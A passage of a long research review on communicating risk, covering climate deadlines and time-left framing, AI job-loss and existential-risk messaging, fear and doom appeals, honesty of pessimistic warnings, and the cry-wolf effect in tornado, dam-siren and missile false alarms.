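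The article that rejected the deadline also raised response efficacy, but only the deadline article raised support for political action above the control group's level. This doesn't prove that the deadline article was more persuasive, because one effect can just reach statistical significance while a slightly smaller one just misses it. Finding out which was more persuasive would require comparing the two articles directly.

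Another limitation is that the control group read nothing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of reading about climate change at all. Any article that described climate change as serious might have caused some of the increase in concern.

Kohl and Stenhouse found no sign that the deadline made people disengage, which is evidence against the fear that it would alienate most of the public. But a minority can react badly without this showing in the average. If 80% of readers raised their support by five points and 20% lowered it by ten, the average would still rise by two points. The experiment also measured people's reactions only once, years before 2030, so it can't show how they will react if no catastrophe follows.

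### The same date in different words

"Twelve years left" is a time-left frame, which states a date as the time remaining. Özlem Tetik and David Faro studied the effect of changing only this wording. They found that 93% of the online news articles they examined from the previous 24 years used a calendar date, such as "by 2046", perhaps because "within 20 years" needs updating every year.

*Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) describes a series of experiments in which one group saw a date and another saw the equivalent number of years. The table gives the main results, with felt time on a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

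| What participants read about | People | Outcome | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon rainforest becoming savannah by 2064, or in 41 years | 400 | Felt time | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| Andean bears facing extinction by 2063, or within 40 years | 800 in both bear versions | Felt time | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Andean bears keeping a healthy population over the same period | as above | Felt time | 4.31 | 4.23 |
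| Drought displacing 700 million people by 2030, or in 7 years | 23,035 | Opened the article | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Andean bears facing extinction by 2062, or the equivalent in years | 295 | Chose the bears' charity | 41% | 54% |

The time-left frame made threats feel closer, but it made almost no difference when the bears were safe. Earlier research had found the opposite effect for good news, such as receiving money. Tetik and Faro confirmed this by asking 201 people to imagine a payment of $3,500, described both as due in five months and as due in October 2023. Of those who would have to pay, 62% said the five-month version felt shorter, while 58% of those who would receive the money said it felt longer. King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026), which covers the work's publication in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, attributes the effect on threats to a feeling that time is counting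 down.

Tetik and Faro ran the drought test outside the laboratory, working with a news app that sent its users a notification in one of the two wordings. They counted how many users opened the article. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* describes the difference as 25% greater engagement, but the rounded percentages in the table imply about 32%. The time-left frame brought in five or six more readers for every thousand notifications. With either wording, more than 97% of users did not open the article. For a newspaper or charity, a few extra readers at no extra cost are worth having, but opening an article is a very small step towards preventing a drought.

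The donation test involved real money, because the researchers gave $100 to the charity chosen by one randomly selected participant. The measured difference was 13 points, but with only 295 people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Participants had to choose between a charity for bears and one for sea turtles, so the experiment shows that the wording can move money from one cause to another. It doesn't show that people would give more in total, which is what London Business School suggests.

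Health research suggests that wording can change how close a danger feels. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, compared describing a hazard as happening every day with describing it as happening every year. Across three studies, the daily version made the risk seem closer and more concrete. It also raised people's estimates of their own risk and made them more likely to say they would take precautions.

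Effects of this kind don't always replicate. Ballard and Lewandowsky argued that a climate projection is more convincing if it gives a definite temperature and a range of years, instead of a definite year and a range of temperatures. *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?* reports two failures to replicate this result. Tetik and Faro's main finding is better supported because it appeared with several different threats, but replication by an independent team would strengthen it further.

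### Moving the date

Forecasters also disagree about the date, and a campaigner might expect an earlier one to win more support. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The texts differed only in the year given, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how much they worried about losing work and rated several policies.

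Reading a forecast with an earlier date generally did not make people more worried about job loss, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). It also did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group, but they didn't support the policies any more strongly.

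A longer news item from the same university, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself about worry. It first states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but later reports the opposite pattern, with only the 2060 date significantly increasing worry. The second version matches the abstract, so the first is probably a mistake.

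The researchers suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more believable than a forecast of mass automation within two years. If so, a very early date can make a warning less credible long before the date arrives. But they did not test whether participants believed the forecasts, and the result may be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among several comparisons.

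With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two dates. The results therefore rule out a large effect of the date on policy support in that survey, but the experiment could easily have missed one as small as the effect on the news app, about 0.04 standard deviations. Attitudes may also have changed since March 2024, as people have gained more experience of AI.

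### How the results fit together

Menon and Zhang's results are compatible with Tetik and Faro's, because Tetik and Faro changed only the wording of the forecast, while Menon and Zhang changed the forecast itself. Menon and Zhang's participants therefore had to decide whether to believe it. Reading "in 7 years" instead of "by 2030" gives people no new claim to doubt, but they may reject a prediction that AI will take over most jobs in two years.

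The experiments with the climate article and the AI forecasts both compared people who read about a threat with people who did not, and in both the readers were more concerned. Kohl and Stenhouse did not vary the date, so their results don't show that a 12-year deadline is more effective than a 22-year one. Menon and Zhang varied the date and found that it made little difference.

The two experiments differ on political support. This may be because people can agree that climate change should be a government priority without committing to a particular cost, whereas a universal basic income would be expensive and limits on automation would affect businesses. People may also worry more about a danger without believing that a particular policy would reduce it. Menon and Zhang note that other studies also found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against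 it.

People sometimes work harder for a cause that feels close. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, repeatedly asked 3,055 people in six countries to choose between resting and clicking boxes on a screen at 50–95% of their own top speed. In half of the rounds, clicking earned more money for a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and in the other half for one that provides food. Before the task, participants did one of 11 exercises designed to encourage action on climate change, or read an unrelated text.

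Two of the exercises consistently made people more willing to work for the climate charity. One made the effects of climate change feel closer, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect people's way of life. The work was tiring and the donations were real, so this is better evidence of action than a survey answer. But a danger can feel remote because it is uncertain, affects other places or threatens a different kind of person, as well as because it lies in the future, so we can't infer from this result what a deadline alone would do. Nearly half of the eligible people who reached the task were also excluded because they misunderstood the instructions or missed too many rounds, so those who remained were probably unusually attentive.

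Each round of clicking lasted ten seconds, whereas reducing a major risk takes years of work, votes or donations. None of these experiments measured whether people were still acting a month later, and none of them was about human extinction. The closest case was the extinction of Andean bears, which doesn't threaten the people reading about it. A threat to everyone might provoke a stronger response, or it might make people feel helpless.

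The time-left frame is still a reasonable choice for a communicator with a well-supported date, since it has no drawbacks and doesn't change the forecast. Quoting the early end of a range as if it were the expected date is harder to justify. It makes the warning less accurate, and Menon and Zhang's results suggest it may not increase support for policies.

Many existential risks, including nuclear war, have no date to count down to. The daily wording that Chandran and Menon tested works for hazards that harm people every day, such as disease, so it doesn't suit nuclear war either. A communicator who estimates the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year could instead say there is about a 10% chance of it in the next ten years. This gives listeners a period they can plan for, without implying that they are safe until it ends or doomed afterwards.

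## What happens when people are told it may be too late?

Someone who says "We have almost no time left" may mean that people can still prevent the catastrophe if they act now, that they will probably fail even if they try, or that nothing anyone does could change the outcome. The danger may be equally terrible in all three cases, but the messages differ in response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action would work.

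Many campaigners avoid the two bleaker messages because they fear that hopelessness paralyses people. Speakers who think the chances are poor reply that a more hopeful message would mislead the public. Experiments can test whether hopelessness paralyses people, but they can't settle how honest a speaker should be.

### Why fear might lead to inaction

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential explanation of how people respond to a frightening message in two steps. Suppose a woman reads that the tap water in her street contains lead. She first judges how much harm lead does and how likely it is to be in her own water. If the threat seems small, she stops thinking about it.

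If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers whether a filter would remove the lead (response efficacy) and whether she could afford and fit one (self-efficacy). If she thinks both are true, she tries to control the danger by buying a filter. If she thinks filters don't work, or that she could never afford one, she tries to control her fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, rejecting the message and playing down the threat as typical ways of doing this. The woman might stop reading about the water, or decide that the scientists are exaggerating.

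The model predicts that an "act now" message will work, because it combines a serious threat with a way to reduce it, and that "almost hopeless" and "already over" messages will make people defensive.

Turning away from a danger can be reasonable. If the woman could do nothing about the lead, she would be right to spend her time on something else. Fear control does harm when people wrongly conclude that nothing would help.

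### Do frightening messages backfire?

A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. About four in five samples concerned health. The researchers compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none, and measured how closely their attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the advice. The table gives the differences between the groups, in standard deviations.

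| Comparison | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 |
| Message included an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Message recommended a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Message recommended a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
| Subject was the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 |
| Very frightening compared with moderately frightening | 21 | −0.05 |

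An effect of 0.29 means the typical person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. An efficacy statement tells people that the action would work or that they can do it. Fear appeals that included such a statement had about twice the effect of those that didn't, as Witte's model predicts. But those without one still worked on average, which contradicts the stronger claim that fear backfires unless it comes with reassurance.

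Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones, although with only 21 samples the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that researchers had found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

That conclusion doesn't cover the message that it is too late. A fear appeal, by their definition, warns of harm to people who don't follow its advice, so a message that no advice would help isn't a fear appeal. Leaving out an efficacy statement is also very different from denying efficacy, because someone who reads a frightening leaflet about tetanus probably already believes that the vaccine works, even if the leaflet doesn't say so.

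Experiments that varied efficacy come closer to testing hopelessness. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a frightening message had no effect on the intentions of 277 people in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) but a large effect on those of 278 people in the high-efficacy condition (0.81). Frightening messages seemed to backfire when efficacy was low in two other experiments (−0.55 and −0.60), but those comparisons involved only 42 and 22 people, so chance could explain these results. In another small experiment, a frightening message had about the same effect with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59).

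Other reviews reach less favourable conclusions about fear. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these results with a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, in which the effect of a threat depended on efficacy. There is also less evidence about what people do than about what they intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

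The results for repeated actions matter most for existential risk, which takes years of work to reduce.

### The doom message in 63 countries

In a much larger experiment, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a gloomy message about climate change against ten alternatives. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports results from 59,440 people in 63 countries, most of them recruited through online survey platforms between July 2022 and July 2023. The team asked other researchers for ideas and narrowed the 36 proposals to 11.

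| Intervention | What participants did |
|---|---|
| Negative emotion ("doom and gloom") | Read about the worst consequences of climate change and rated their emotions before and after |
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about how climate change would affect them |
| Letter to the future | Wrote to a child who would read the letter as an adult in 2055 |
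| Future self | Wrote to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Collective action | Read about successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer |
| Working together | Read a flier inviting them to join others, then answered 15 questions about it |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people are taking action |
| Other people's concern | Guessed how many people in their country consider climate change an emergency, then saw the real figure |
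| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree |
| Way of life | Read that protecting the environment is patriotic and preserves their way of life |
| Loyalty and authority | Read a short appeal to national identity, with a picture of someone holding the flag |

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They then measured four outcomes.

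| Outcome | How they measured it | Most effective intervention | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Ratings of four statements from 0 to 100 | Psychological distance, up 2.3% | None |
| Policy support | Ratings of nine policies from 0 to 100 | Letter to the future, up 2.6% | None on average |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about eating less meat and dairy | Doom message, up 12.1% | Up 12.1% |
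| Tree planting | Up to eight pages of searching for numbers, each of which paid for a tree | None beat the control group | Fewer trees |

Of the 11 messages, people shared the doom message most often, but on average it didn't increase support for any policy. It reduced policy support among people whose belief in climate change was low or moderate. They were a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100.

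Some members of the team interpret the tree-planting result as evidence of paralysis. In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, they write that gloomy messages can "demoralize the public into inaction". But two interventions that weren't gloomy, the letter to the future and the flier about working together, also reduced tree planting. The interventions that reduced it were the ones that took longest. Because tree planting came at the end of the survey, participants may have run out of time or patience.

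Vlasceanu and colleagues checked this by adjusting for the time each intervention took. With that adjustment, five of the other interventions increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. The researchers mention helplessness as one possible explanation and call for more research.

The task also made improvement hard to detect, because 53% of the control group completed all eight pages and no message could have made them plant more. In Cutler and colleagues' clicking task, by contrast, making climate change feel closer increased effort.

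The doom message is a further reason for caution, because the published extract doesn't say that it was too late to act. It describes how bad climate change could be, telling readers that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

The collective-action text was closer to "act now", since it told readers that there was still time to act and gave examples of people who had succeeded. It increased policy support among people with modest to high belief in climate change. This fits Kohl and Stenhouse's results for the climate deadline article. It also fits Witte's model, but the two texts differed in many ways besides efficacy.

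Experts are not good at predicting which messages will change behaviour. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how American participants would respond. The academics did better on beliefs and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Campaigners who are sure that gloom paralyses people, or that it spurs them to act, should be less confident.

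### Warnings about AI

Research on AI messages has addressed different questions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for warnings that would mobilise the American public. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 people to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Each person judged 15 sets.

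Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the existential messages would have persuaded anyone on their own. Even if all six themes were effective, one would still rank last. The method also measures which messages people find compelling, and the study didn't track whether participants later signed a petition or contacted a politician. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue for a campaign built on everyday concerns. Their results support that strategy, so an independent replication would be valuable.

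Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when reminded of their own death. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory and found support for none of them, although some of the groups they compared were small. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that public interest rose sharply after news of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot, even though that story is also a reminder of death. They also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which better fits both the low score and the rise in interest.

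Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, run at the University of Zurich in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 British people. One group read five news headlines about existential risk, another read headlines about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

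The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

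Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate can address both kinds of risk. The experiments support this for ordinary readers over a few minutes. They can't show whether politicians or newspapers, whose time is more limited, neglect present harms when they discuss extinction. Because participants were exposed only once, the experiments also can't show how people respond to years of warnings, which may tire them.

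The two AI studies show that Americans find extinction a less compelling theme than jobs, but that headlines about extinction can still raise concern. Neither study tested a message saying that the catastrophe was unavoidable, so they don't show what effect such a message would have.

### Poor chances and useful action

People often confuse whether a warning is true with whether it helps. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk from AI are "not constructive". Whether such narratives discourage people or move them to act is not evidence of how large the risk is. A speaker should base her beliefs on evidence about the danger, and use evidence about persuasion only to decide how to explain it.

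A speaker who thinks the chances are poor can often be honest without telling people that action is useless. Response efficacy depends on how much an action would change the risk, which is separate from how high the risk is. These invented figures show the difference.

| Message | Chance of catastrophe if people do nothing more | Chance if they act | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
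| Almost hopeless | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Already over | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

In the "almost hopeless" case, people will probably fail. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 5 percentage points would save 410 million lives in expectation, which would justify an enormous effort. Someone who hears only "we will probably fail" may not realise this.

Listeners may still find the 5-point reduction discouraging. A water filter makes its owner safe, but someone who helps to cut the risk from 95% to 90% is still in great danger, and her own share of the reduction is tiny. Witte's model suggests that she may turn away from the message even if she understands the figures. A speaker can't honestly solve this by promising safety, but can name a specific action the listener can take and explain how it would help reduce the risk.

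The evidence that bleak messages paralyse people is too weak to justify hiding a bleak estimate, though the concern is reasonable. Most of the experiments tested fear rather than hopelessness, and the tree-planting result has other plausible explanations. Softening an estimate also carries risks. A government told that the chance of failure is 10%, when its adviser believes it is 90%, may neglect food stocks, shelters and other preparations for failure. If the public later learns what the adviser believed, it will have good reason to distrust her next warning.

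A speaker who fears extinction but campaigns only on jobs and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, can mislead people without saying anything false. She may care about jobs too, but her supporters won't know her main reason for campaigning, and they may be satisfied with a law that protects children from chatbots and does nothing about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that she could mention extinction as well without making people care less about present harms.

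To be honest with her audience, a pessimist must also say how uncertain she is. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 95% may have good reasons, but she should add that hardly any of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an estimate that high.

A speaker should say what it is too late for before saying that it is already over. If it became too late to keep warming below 1.5 °C, people could still keep it below 2 °C. If nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, governments might still save millions of lives with masks and vaccines. It is accurate to say that it is already over only if no action would reduce the harm. In that case, the honest course is to say so and let people decide how to spend the time they have.

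In the "almost hopeless" case, she could say: "I think we will probably fail. If governments do nothing more, I put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. The treaty now before parliament could cut that to 90%, and your representative votes on it in March." This tells her listeners how bleak she believes the situation is and still gives them something to do.

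## Do repeated false alarms make the public stop responding?

The villagers in Aesop's fable stopped responding after a few false alarms, and even an honest warning can turn out to be one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the laboratory by threatening people with a painful shock and then cancelling it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) is still the starting point for research on the subject.

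Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, draws on Breznitz for another reason people might hesitate to respond to later warnings. Those who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and may assume they wasted their effort.

Losing trust in warnings leads to more deaths only if it changes what people do. Someone who half-believes a tornado warning may still go down to the basement, because it takes a minute and could save their life. Researchers therefore need to measure behaviour as well as trust.

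### Three studies of tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. If the cry-wolf effect is strong, people in places with a higher share of false alarms should be less likely to respond to warnings and more likely to die in tornadoes.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used regression to analyse deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Holding other factors constant, it found 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries when the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. It estimates that a fall in the national ratio during the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

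Deaths could rise this much without a large fall in the share of people who take shelter. Suppose 70% of people shelter, and sheltering cuts the risk of death by nine-tenths. If the share who shelter fell to 65%, deaths would rise by 12%, and if it fell to 58%, they would rise by 29%. Most deaths in this example are among people who don't shelter, so adding a few more people to that group makes a large difference.

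Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, the outcome that matters most, but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may also have more dangerous tornadoes or poorer shelter. If the regression didn't fully allow for such differences, its estimate of the effect of false alarms would include deaths they did not cause.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people by telephone what they had done during one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings in their area between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the event. For every ten percentage points added to the local false alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were 18% lower. If half the people in one county acted, about 45% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. For the same ten-point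 difference, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower.

Other differences between households also mattered. Having a family emergency plan was associated with higher odds of acting, and the difference was as large as that associated with a false alarm ratio 39 points lower.

The people interviewed did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although over half the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted. This is hard to explain if false alarms work by making people distrust warnings, because the people who noticed the most false alarms should then have responded least.

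Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution about their main result, and the study's design justifies it. The 804 people lived in only 17 areas, so the analysis compared at most 17 different false-alarm ratios. The areas also had very different storms. Two had only a false alarm, while others had EF4 tornadoes, the second-highest grade on the American scale. Where no tornado appeared, fewer people may have sheltered because they saw no danger. The false alarm probably also raised the area's ratio, which covered three years, including the year of the storm. Higher ratios would then go with less sheltering even if earlier false alarms had no effect on anyone.

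A larger survey found no such pattern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local warnings. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false. Respondents guessed 39%, and their guesses barely correlated with the actual figures. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted.

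| Study | Evidence | Effect of a higher actual ratio | Effect of a higher perceived ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Tornado casualties, 1986–2004 | 12–29% more deaths per standard deviation | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 people, 17 events | Odds of acting 18% lower per ten points | None found |
| Lim and colleagues | 4,162 people, 12 states | None found | Odds of acting 8% higher per ten points |

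The last result in the table is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, and Lim and colleagues call it puzzling. One possible explanation is that people who take warnings seriously also notice and remember more of the false ones. Lim and colleagues also cite Jauernic and van den Broeke's 2017 study of Nebraska students, which found that students who thought more warnings were false were less likely to seek shelter.

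Chance alone would not easily explain the difference between the two larger surveys. Given the margins of error that Lim and colleagues report, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher could have reduced the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one half of their data and 6% in the other, both well below Trainor and colleagues' 18%. But the 18% is probably less certain than it looks, because people in the same area experienced the same storm, so their responses are not fully independent.

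Lim and colleagues' data also have weaknesses. Their survey relied on people's memories of an earlier tornado, which may be inaccurate, and it could not include people who ignored a warning and died. The average county had only about 13 warnings in five years, so a single confirmed tornado could change its false-alarm ratio by eight points, and a measure this noisy can hide a real effect.

Respondents' explanations suggest that distrust was a minor reason for not acting. About 33% said they had not believed the storm was a threat and 21% said past experience suggested they were safe, while only 11% said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The answer about past experience could still reflect earlier false alarms. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 38% agreed they would second-guess future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.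 They also reported much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, after a false alarm than during a warning.

### What controlled experiments add

An experiment can avoid the problem of comparing one county with another by giving similar people different numbers of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide, over a series of trials, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. In each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and received advice from a decision aid.

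More false alarms reduced compliance, but Lim and colleagues describe the effect as moderate. Lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Participants were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) measured how much people would pay for protection against extreme weather. They recruited 2,000 British residents for an online game of ten rounds, each representing a season. Participants started every season with 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if extreme weather came and they had no protection. They first saw a forecast of the probability of extreme weather, which included a warning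 if that probability was 60% or higher.

Each participant then stated the most she would pay for full protection. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price between 0 and 500 points. If the price was no higher than her offer, she bought protection at that price. Otherwise she went without protection. She had no reason to misstate her offer, because it affected whether she bought protection but not the price.

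The researchers assigned participants in rotation to one of three forecasting systems, without telling them how accurate it was. One system was accurate, one issued too many warnings and one issued too few. The true risk was the same for all three groups and averaged 50% a season. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference between the groups' offers came from their experience in the first nine.

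| | Accurate system | Too many warnings | Too few warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons with a warning | 51% | 83% | 16% |
| Share of warnings that were false | 25% | 58% | 81% |
| Seasons with a missed alarm | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| Average offer in season ten, after a warning | 330 points | 305 points | 349 points |
| Average offer in season ten, with no warning | 170 points | 170 points | 202 points |

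After a warning, people who had experienced many false alarms offered 25 points less (about 8%, or 0.20 standard deviations) than those with the accurate system. They still offered far more than people who had received no warning. By contrast, people who had experienced many missed alarms offered 32 points more when there was no warning and 19 points more when there was one.

The third column shows that the false alarm ratio alone doesn't determine how people respond. About four in five of this system's warnings were false, the worst ratio of the three, yet people offered the most after a warning. They had seen only one or two warnings in nine seasons but about four disasters that came without warning. Similarly, villagers who often lost sheep to unnoticed wolves might run at any shout, even from a boy who was usually wrong.

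Responding somewhat less after false alarms is also reasonable. An extreme season followed only 42% of warnings from the system that warned too often, compared with 75% from the accurate system. Someone who relied only on these frequencies and wanted the highest average payout should have offered about 160 points less. Offers fell by only 25 points, so participants seem to have trusted warnings more than their record justified.

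One reason may be that every forecast stated a probability. People offered more when that probability was higher, an effect that reached about 1.1 standard deviations, over five times the size of the cry-wolf effect. People who had experienced many false alarms adjusted their offers to the probability just as much as those with the accurate system.

The damage from false alarms also lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth season about as much as those in seasons seven to nine. Recent missed alarms, however, mattered more than early ones. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

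The group with many false alarms also received more warnings in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the cry-wolf effect from alarm fatigue, though fatigue is unlikely because participants saw only seven or eight warnings in about ten minutes. But risking £5 in a short online game is very different from deciding whether to leave home.

### A dam siren and a missile alert

Carnation, Washington, a town of just over 2,000 people, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could surge down the river and flood the town. The warning siren is tested every Wednesday at noon, and residents know to head for higher ground if they hear it at any other time.

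In July 2020, the siren sounded and a recorded message announced that the dam had failed. People rushed to leave and traffic blocked the roads. The siren went on for more than 40 minutes before residents learned that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. Nautilus reports that this was the first of eight false alarms in four years.

The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". Collienne Becker, a resident who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. She no longer trusts the siren, but it still distresses her enough that she leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the test. The director of the local senior centre, by contrast, said the false alarms had made her organisation better prepared to evacuate.

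These are a few people's accounts, and some residents may have gone elsewhere or quickly learned that the alarm was false. Still, the accounts suggest a much stronger effect than the tornado surveys did. Carnation's residents had never known the siren to sound for a real emergency, and responding meant leaving town, which takes far more effort than going down to a basement.

Hawaii's false alarm was a single event. At 8:08 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across the state showed an emergency alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The correction came 38 minutes later. Some people called relatives to say goodbye, some assumed the alert was a mistake, and a few went to the beach to drink wine. Many checked what their neighbours were doing or looked for news online.

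A follow-up survey by the disaster researcher Sarah DeYoung and colleagues found opposite reactions to the false alarm. At least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time. DeYoung told Nautilus that false alarms have led to extreme vigilance in some communities and reduced vigilance in others. An average could hide both reactions. The survey answers show only what people intended to do, and nobody knows how the people of Hawaii would respond to a second missile alert.

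### When an explanation helps

In a briefing note, Mackie advises authorities to explain why a false alarm happened. Mackie distinguishes one false alarm from many, and argues that people who understand the reason for a single false alarm will usually respond as readily to the next warning. The note contains no data for this claim, but there are reasons to think an explanation helps in some cases.

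An explanation should help most when it shows that the warning was reasonable at the time. If forecasters issued a warning because a storm had begun to rotate, and the storm then weakened, they would be right to warn again in the same situation. Many people don't assume that a false alarm was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a justified warning of something that didn't happen as predicted, but 35% described a warning given without good reason, and some of them thought the authorities had lied. The US National Weather Service had no routine way of telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

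A better explanation might correct such beliefs, but the survey gives little reason to expect it to change behaviour much. People who considered false alarms unjustified were about as likely to take protective action as those who considered them justified.

An explanation can also confirm that a system is unreliable. After one false alarm in Carnation, officials could blame a work crew's mistake and say they had fixed the problem. By the sixth, residents needed a working siren more than another explanation, and the town declared a state of emergency and demanded repairs.

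Stating the uncertainty in advance may work better than explaining it afterwards. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a tornado and none comes, the outcome is the one she said was more likely. Mackie compares a well-constructed warning to fire insurance, which is worth buying even if the house never burns down. LeClerc and Joslyn's results support giving a probability, although people would still have good reason to doubt the forecaster after a long run of 30% forecasts with no tornado.

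### How large the effect is, and what it depends on

For weather warnings, the cry-wolf effect seems to be real but usually small. In the best-controlled experiment, people spent about 8% less on protection when the false alarm ratio was more than twice as high. Survey estimates range from no detectable effect to a drop of about five percentage points in the share of people who act for each ten-point rise in the ratio. Even a five-point drop could lead to many more deaths in a large disaster.

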